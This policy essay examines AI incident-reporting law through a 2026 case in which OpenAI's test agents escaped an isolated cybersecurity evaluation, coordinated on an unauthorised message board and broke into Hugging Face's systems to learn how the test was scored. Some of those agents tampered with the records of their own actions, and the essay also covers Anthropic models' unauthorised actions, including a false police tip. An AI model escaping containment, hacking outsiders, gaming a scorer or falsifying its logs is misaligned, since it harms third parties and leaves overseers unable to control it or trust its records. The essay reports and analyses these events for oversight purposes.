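No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a patchwork of laws written for other purposes. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and neither investors nor consumers lost anything.

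Merken and Scarcella mention a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm, but neither has become law.

For now the federal government relies on demands and voluntary commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. The White House's AI task force issued its demand for immediate disclosure in October. According to Hoefer, the process it is designing would cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. No general reporting statute backs the demand, and "immediately" doesn't specify which events count or what a company has to say about them.

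Days later, NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published a more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for highly capable AI.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents with little human supervision. Three of the practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

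The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or measures that keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions do not count as uninstructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

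The state laws leave out many of these events because nobody is hurt. The federal definitions still don't cover the theft of model weights by human attackers, and no company has to follow the document. But state laws could in principle give a voluntary federal document legal force. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead. Once a developer declares this choice, it violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

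Similar gaps are common elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Should near misses and internal incidents be reportable?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached and AI developers that chose to disclose them. California officials said one of the most serious, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

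A law that requires reports only after harm also selects events partly by luck. Two companies could have the same fault in the same model, and only the one whose agent happened to reach a hospital's computers would have to report it, even though the other company's engineers may know just as much about the fault.

Near-miss reports could also help people who doubt that AI will be catastrophic. Hoefer points out that a large collection of them would show which events look alarming in testing but rarely progress towards harm. A regulator with only a few dramatic disclosures can't identify those events. If agents often get past one control but almost never past the second, that is evidence for the normal-technology forecast, and a regime that records only disasters would not collect it.

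A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow approach, telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit is sensible because some incidents at AI companies reveal nothing about AI. If criminals trick an employee into handing over payroll records, for example, data-breach laws may already apply.

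But the limit doesn't require a threshold as high as California's. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. A state could adopt that distinction and leave out the payroll theft, while still requiring a report when a company's own agent breaks into someone else's computers.

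The volume of reports is a more serious problem for GovAI's proposal. The federal practices advise companies to assume, when designing their security, that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses. If that is right, a duty to report every foreseeable risk of a control incident could produce a huge number of reports, and companies would disagree about what was foreseeable. Severity scores would help, but the agencies list those as future work. Candid reports are also risky for companies because, as Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use an account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed.

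If the threshold is very high, a lack of reports doesn't show whether companies are complying. At a hearing in August 2026, California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when the state passed it, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A lower threshold would produce some reports in an ordinary year, and a company that never filed any would stand out.

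Much of this disagreement depends on assuming that every reportable event needs the same kind of report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes a formal notification to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A state could require a report within 72 hours when an agent seriously defeats its developer's controls or affects an outsider, whether or not anyone is hurt. Lesser near misses could be handled more like the continuous exchange, with large developers adding them to the confidential summaries they already send every three months, as counts by type with a few described in detail. Officials would then see the patterns without receiving thousands of urgent notifications, though three months would be too long to wait if AI began improving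 itself as fast as the transformative forecast predicts.

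## Testing the rules on a new kind of event: the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn weaknesses in software into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got online and worked together. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the test's scoring system, though no person had told them to.

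The episode is a good test of the reporting rules because it fits them awkwardly. It happened during internal use, mostly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and damaged an outsider's systems without injuring anyone.

### From the first signs to the public reports

Most of the dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

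| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
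| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs |
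| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and connect their two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official tells a hearing that the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold |
| 26 August | Outside investigators and OpenAI publish their reports |

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office.

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

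According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with its public models and datasets. At that point Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the agents were using. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

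OpenAI's account changed over the following weeks. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. A week later, it added that they had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. The August reports disclosed the warning signs from May and June, and the outside investigators concluded that the agents were mostly interested in how the scorer worked, because many had already given up on solving their tasks legitimately. A regulator who received only the first version, which contained about as much as California's form requires, would have been told the wrong motive and nothing about the earlier warning signs.

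### Applying the state definition

Only California's SB 53 was in force that summer, but New York and Illinois share its definition of a critical safety incident, so California's experience is a preview of theirs.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through each part of that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They quickly rule out the three categories that require harm, which leaves only the one for models that deceive their developers.

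One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done this, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. A more innocent interpretation, they add, is that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

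The August investigation only partly answers this question. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of those records contained some falsified entries. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. In the cases they examined, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer, not humans. A state lawyer could argue that an agent that deceived OpenAI's scorer was deceiving its developer. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

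The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to measure their hacking skills against assigned targets in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that OpenAI designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they consider this condition arguably met.

They find it hardest to show that the event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below the scale of disaster in the legal definition. They accept that autonomous hacking increases the damage an AI system could do, but so do most improvements in AI capabilities.

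There is also a reasonable argument that the episode revealed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this was such an attack. The condition also concerns the risk an event reveals, which can be much larger than the damage it did. OpenAI itself publicly called the episode a "warning shot" for the world, so it would have some trouble telling a regulator that the risk had not materially increased.

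California disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence about deception.

This timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the definition. A regulator often can't tell whether an event involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, but reports are meant to supply that information. If SB 53 had applied and its 15-day deadline had run from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August. The company had the agents' records by then but was still trying to understand them.

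The break-in can be classified much more quickly under other definitions. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automated entry in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, classes the event as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The voluntary federal definitions would also cover the break-in, and probably some of the activity in May and June, before Hugging Face was affected.

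Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 at the time but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

### Did Europe's rules require a report?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the AI Office or did so by choice. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

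Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, and adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 relates to market access. But the exemption does not cover real-world testing. OpenAI designed a closed test, but its agents carried out a real attack, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

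Whether a report was mandatory could depend on which model took part. The investigators attribute about 95% of the agents to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as publicly deployed. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes some of the damage to Sol agents, including copying part of a private dataset into a public one. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, an exemption for unreleased models would not cover its share of the attack. If the internal model had acted alone, the case for a mandatory report would have been weaker, although the danger would have been nearly the same.

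It is also debatable whether the break-in was a "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in that definition vague or undefined. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the most plausible grounds are serious harm to property or, if the agents exposed personal data, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains how to report incidents involving high-risk systems but explicitly excludes reports about general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, may give the clearest instruction because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches by name.

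OpenAI's handling of two other events shows how unsettled the reporting threshold is. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the takeover met the legal definition, since an inactive website full of agents' messages is hardly serious harm to property. Hennis, who trains companies in AI compliance, suggests that filing was easier because the Code's signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

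OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security problem, the "RubyGems" incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. The AI Office knew about the problem and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, also notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face attack and about break-ins by an Anthropic model, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. It had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. The EU could therefore ask for more information whether or not OpenAI had a duty to report.

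### What one disclosure set off

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, or about one in every 47,000 runs. It later found a fourth in a batch left out of the first search. Meta also disclosed break-ins by its own systems.

One encouraging result is that OpenAI's disclosure gave other developers something specific to look for, and at least one of them found it in records it already held. A learning regime is supposed to spread information between companies in this way, and here it happened without a regulator passing anything on.

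But the Anthropic cases went unnoticed, or at least unreported, until another company's embarrassment prompted the search. The missed batch shows that a search like this gives only a minimum count. A regulator could easily mistake three reports for three incidents, when the number reported depends on which records someone has checked and how carefully.

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, including the visa applications and the false police tip, which it had missed for about two months. Anthropic itself told the police, who had not already made the incident public. These events caused far less trouble than the Hugging Face attack, and California's law would not have required reports of events like these. They are still useful evidence about how models behave when they can't complete a task as intended.

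### What the investigators agreed not to examine

Wijk and colleagues had unusual access to OpenAI. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits, reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They estimate that this use was worth roughly $400,000.

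The limits were just as important. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators reviewed was from 7 July or later. This excluded the first signs in May, as well as the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, and their actions and reasoning. They also agreed to leave out:

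- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- the full extent of the security compromise
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes were adequate
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

The investigation therefore explains very little about OpenAI, though it explains a lot about the agents. In July, Arnold and Llerena asked how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether similar incidents should have warned it. OpenAI's August reports partly answer all three questions, and the answers are unflattering to the company. But the investigators' remit did not include checking OpenAI's report, and they did not see it before publication.

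OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they add that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

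The records were also so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them. Legal power to compel access would not solve this problem alone, because a government investigator would have faced the same volume of material.

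### Two readings of the disclosures

On a favourable reading, voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI announced its role one day after connecting its agents to the attack, although California later said that state law did not require a report. OpenAI also let outsiders examine sensitive records and disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs in May. Competitors then checked their own systems. The software's maker received details of the flaws so that it could fix them, and Hugging Face had already closed the route the agents had used. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology could reasonably argue that ordinary cybersecurity practice achieved most of what a reporting law would have.

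The less favourable reading is that disclosure worked because Hugging Face had spoken first. By 21 July the attack was public and had been reported to the police. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

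OpenAI's statement in July that its own security team had discovered the activity was true but incomplete. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's internal systems, which the technical report treats as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had not identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. But OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted the company about them, so it might well have discovered the connection even if Hugging Face had said nothing. We cannot know whether OpenAI would then have told the public.

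The German wiki is the closest comparison. The takeover happened in the spring, no victim had publicised it, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. Reuters linked it to the company in early September. In October, by contrast, Anthropic told government bodies about events that those bodies had not publicly complained about. But by then California's attorney general had announced an investigation of OpenAI, and every frontier developer had good reason to expect questions.

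The cases give the less generous reading only moderate support. Disclosure was fastest where an outsider had already gone public, and it took months in the other cases with known dates. Some of that delay came from slow detection rather than reluctance to report. The sample is also biased because it contains no event that a company found and kept secret.

Because disclosure was voluntary, the company also controlled which details it released. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that people in the industry asked basic questions about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided answering because the investigation was ongoing. More than a month passed before the full reports came out. Members of Congress demanded key records but, according to Mission Local, received little.

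A mandatory rule might have brought the story out earlier. Suppose a state had required reports of serious control failures during internal use, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If the 72 hours had begun with the alert of 27 June, the state would have received a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. If they had begun with the observations in late May, the report would have arrived about six weeks before the entry. Six weeks may be long enough for a capable regulator to ask why the tests were still running, though 11 days would be very tight.

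People at OpenAI saw the early signs without understanding them. On-call staff thought that the run could continue, and the leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise what the agents' messages meant. Staff who see no reason to stop a test are unlikely to conclude that they have a reportable incident. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it worked this out in hindsight. Under tightened internal rules, it now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A reporting law could use similarly simple triggers, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. An engineer can recognise that at once, without first deciding whether it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic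 risk.

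## Getting companies and individuals to report

An event can go unreported because staff misread the warning signs, as OpenAI's did, or for other reasons. Someone has to notice the event, recognise that the rules cover it and decide to report it. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, about 34% of the events covered by the rules get reported.

In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) divide US data breaches into four groups: those that become public, those that companies disclose only to customers or officials, those that companies detect but tell nobody about, and those that companies never detect. Retailers and other general businesses had the highest share of breaches caused by hacking but the lowest overall rate of breaches, 2 to 12 times lower than in other sectors. Bisogni and colleagues infer that these businesses fail to detect many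 breaches, though some of the gap could be because they have fewer breaches.

### Events that nobody notices or recognises

The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can search patients' records for harm and then check whether anyone reported it. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has done this twice. In the earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, hospitals' own systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Hospital administrators said staff had not seen another 61% as reportable. The remaining 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

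In the follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals missed 49% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. The large apparent improvement over the earlier study may partly reflect a broader count, which included events that hospitals caught through other kinds of surveillance. Staff had dismissed 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and staff conceded that they should have captured 8%. These answers don't suggest much deliberate hiding, although staff had little reason to admit to it.

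The same confusion can easily arise with AI. A bank might treat wrongful loan refusals as part of its model's normal error rate, much as hospital staff treated injuries as known complications.

Even when hospitals had recorded a patient harm event, they often didn't report it outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traced 94 such events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15, and they reported 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Hospitals can lose 1% of their Medicare payments if they don't routinely report certain infections, but a penalty does little when staff misread the rules. One hospital didn't report an infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, when it had developed more than three days after admission.

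Fifteen events are too few to give a precise rate, and the inspectors counted "don't know" as unreported. But their previous study also found little reporting. Of its 293 harm events, state rules covered 35 and hospitals reported 3. These rules were also fairly concrete. It is much harder for an engineer to decide whether an agent's behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" than for a nurse to check when an infection began.

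Doctors report suspected harm from drugs even less often. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had counted reactions through intensive monitoring and compared the count with official reports. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Most serious reactions also went unreported. The median for these was 80% in five studies of general practice, compared with 95% for all reactions, and 95% in five hospital studies.

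If AI incidents went unreported at the median rate, a regulator with 100 reports should suspect that about 1,700 incidents had occurred. With non-reporting rates from 82% to 98%, the total would be between about 560 and 5,000. A regulator who doesn't measure what share of incidents gets reported therefore can't tell a common fault from a rare one.

Reporting rates aren't always this low. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of cases in a study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In a Canadian study it also cites, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

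### What an hour of training did

Figueiras and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, ran a randomised trial covering every National Health System doctor in northern Portugal. They divided the region into 15 areas and assigned the 1,388 doctors in four of them to one-hour training visits, tailored to knowledge gaps found in an earlier study. The other 5,063 doctors were the control group.

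The trained doctors' reporting rate rose about tenfold relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). The increase included reports of serious reactions, which rose about sixfold. The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year.

Before the training, doctors filed only 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, or one per doctor every 130 years. Afterwards, the rate was still only about one per doctor per decade. The trial is good evidence that ignorance and inconvenience suppress reports, and that a regulator can reduce both cheaply. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training combined with reporting forms and reminder cards. But the doctors in the trial mostly had little to lose by reporting. Training and reminders are not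 enough for a company that knows what happened and fears the consequences of reporting it.

### When silence is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will report an event it knows about if:

**filing cost + losses from reporting < chance of discovery × (penalty for silence + losses on discovery)**

A company that reports an incident can face lawsuits and regulatory action and lose customers. It usually loses more if it hides the incident and others discover it, because people then know about the concealment as well as the incident.

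Suppose, with invented figures, that filing a report costs a company $0.1m and leads to $20m of losses. If the company stays silent, there is a 30% chance that someone finds out, in which case the company pays a $1m penalty and loses another $25m. Reporting costs $20.1m, while silence has an expected cost of 30% of $26m, or $7.8m, so the company stays silent.

A regulator can encourage reporting by raising the penalty for failing to report, making unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, or offering a safe harbour, which shields reporters from some penalties or liability for what their reports reveal.

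| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.1m | $7.8m | Silence |
| Safe harbour cuts losses from reporting to $5m | $5.1m | $7.8m | Reporting |
| Penalty of $45m | $20.1m | $21.0m | Reporting |
| 60% chance of discovery | $20.1m | $15.6m | Silence |
| 60% chance of discovery and penalty of $10m | $20.1m | $21.0m | Reporting |
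| Certain discovery | $20.1m | $26.0m | Reporting |

If the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty has to exceed $42m to make reporting cheaper than not reporting, but $8.5m is enough if the chance is 60%. When OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, its chance of discovery was already close to that in the last row of the table, so its disclosure is weak evidence of what companies do when discovery is unlikely.

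A legal safe harbour may not be enough to make companies report. If $10m of the $20m consists of lost customers, reporting would still cost a company with complete immunity from fines and lawsuits $10.1m, which is more than the expected cost of silence. The regulator would also have to keep the report confidential. The size of this commercial loss is uncertain. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites a study in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. Bisogni and colleagues cite another study that found a fall of 0.6% on the day of the announcement, and a third that found no significant effect on share prices.

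### Audits and honest ignorance

Laube and Böhme built a fuller model, in which two firms choose how much to spend on security and whether to report breaches, and a regulator chooses how often to audit them. A firm that the regulator catches with an unreported breach pays the disclosure cost it had tried to avoid, plus a sanction. It therefore reports only if:

**audit probability ≥ disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + sanction)**

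This rule is almost the same as the simpler one, except that concealment adds no losses beyond the sanction. If disclosure costs $20.1m and the sanction is $1m, disclosure is worthwhile only if the chance of an audit is at least 95%. In the simpler model, a 77% chance of discovery is enough because discovery brings larger losses.

If the sanction only equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme calculate that this would mean 40,000 audits in Germany, which had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees. A reporting regime for widespread everyday harm would face the same problem, since it would cover hospitals, banks and employers. A regime for a handful of frontier developers could audit all of them, but each audit would take a great deal of work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI to read most of the records from that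 one incident.

Higher sanctions would reduce the number of audits needed, but an audit can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so a heavy fine for non-reporting would fall on both. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, because the best detection systems in one study caught only about 80% of attacks. Their model implies that mandatory reporting reduces total costs only if breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. Laube and Böhme say there is a lack of evidence for the last condition.

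The model overstates the cost to society by counting fines, even though the state receives the money. But it is too optimistic about audits, which it assumes cost the regulator nothing and never miss a breach.

Punishing only deliberate silence would protect honest firms, but it would also reward a company for not looking for incidents. A developer with poor monitoring would find few incidents to report and face little risk of a fine. The better solution is a separate duty to monitor models and keep records, with its own penalty. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), which presents a related model by the same researchers, suggests that compulsory sharing can push firms to spend too much on detection and too little on prevention. For AI developers, some extra spending on detection would be welcome, given how long Anthropic took to notice the false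 police tip.

### Cruise's incomplete report

Companies can also file a report but leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car operated by Cruise then dragged her 20 feet. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required Cruise to report the crash within a day and include a written account of what happened before, during and after it.

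Cruise's report did not mention the dragging. According to the US Department of Justice, Cruise employees had also left it out when they described the crash to NHTSA on a video call that morning. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems stopped the part showing the dragging from playing. They sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, a further report, due after 10 days, also omitted the dragging. Cruise corrected the record the following month.

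NHTSA requested the video and found the omission by watching it, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). Cruise paid the $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, but maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. It separately admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report, and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement.

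These fines were probably small compared with the commercial damage. Cruise suspended its driverless operations nationwide after California regulators said its cars were a danger to the public (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*). We can't tell how much of the damage came from the incomplete reports and how much from the crash itself.

The disclosure model doesn't explain Cruise's behaviour well. Once Cruise had given the regulator the video, the regulator was almost certain to find out what had happened, so a full written report would have been better for the company. A more ordinary explanation, based on a report that Cruise released in January 2024, is that Cruise's staff wanted to let the "video speak for itself" and were fixated on shifting blame to the human driver (Fortune, 2024).

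A regulator should therefore ask for original records as well as a written summary. With only Cruise's written account, NHTSA would not have known about the dragging. For AI incidents, the log of what an agent did is the equivalent of the video, but California asks only for a "short and plain statement" on its form.

### Aviation's confidential system

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots and other aviation staff some protection when they report their own mistakes. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can still penalise a pilot who broke a rule deliberately.

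The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Nobody knows what share of events pilots reported, but Wei and Heim cite evidence that the reports contain information unavailable elsewhere. They attribute the system's success partly to its protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The US railways copied the system, including NASA's role, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. Protecting reporters was evidently not enough to persuade their employers to take part.

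Wei and Heim suspect that AI might be more like rail. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. AI reports may also be harder to anonymise. A report about a pilot who misheard an instruction could have come from thousands of people, but a report about an unreleased model's unusual behaviour might reveal both the company and the engineer even with the names removed.

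Fear of exposure and reprisal is a major reason individuals don't report, and it persists even when a system is fully anonymous. Anonymous reports are also harder to verify, and investigators can't ask the sender follow-up questions. Confidential reporting, in which a few officials know the reporter's name and remove it before sharing anything, is usually better for AI because the first account of an agent's behaviour will often be incomplete.

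### Do safe harbours excuse negligence?

Safe harbours can weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. In the invented example, an incident costs a company an expected $7.8m if it stays silent. With the safe harbour, the company reports the incident and loses $5.1m, about a third less, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing the next one. A penalty above $42m would also lead the company to report, but without this drawback, because the company would bear the full $20.1m.

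If a less generous safe harbour cut the losses from reporting to $7.5m, the company would still report, at a cost of $7.6m, and would keep almost all of its original incentive to be careful. No regulator will know the figures this accurately, and they will differ between companies. But a regulator can be generous where there is the least danger of excusing negligence. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because nobody was harmed.

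For harm events, the law could bar a victim's lawyer from using the company's report as evidence but still let the victim sue and prove the same facts from other sources. The protection could require a prompt and complete report, a condition Cruise would not have met, and could lapse if the company let the same fault cause harm again. The EU's Code of Practice gives the weaker assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

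Badly drafted exemptions let careless companies avoid reporting. Several US states excused companies from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies relied on this even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research showing that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Many states also let a company not report a breach if its own investigation finds no reasonable likelihood of harm to customers, and Bisogni and colleagues found that companies in those states reported fewer breaches. Lawmakers should be wary of any exemption from AI incident reporting that depends on a company's own view of how dangerous its model is.

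### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Requiring reports seems to increase reporting, although the evidence is rough. Of the events they captured, the hospitals reported 5 of the 15 they had to report (33%) but only 7 of the other 79 (9%). This isn't a fair comparison, because the rules cover only particular kinds of harm, and the inspectors could not count reports to patient safety organisations, which a federal law keeps confidential. For medical products, one analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in a central US government database came from device manufacturers that had to submit them, but this doesn't show how many events the manufacturers failed to report.

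Mandatory regimes generally cover only serious harm. They need definitions precise enough to enforce, and companies exploit vague ones. When NHTSA's rules on safety defects were unclear, some car manufacturers denied that their cars had defects or that the defects affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problems investigators had raised.

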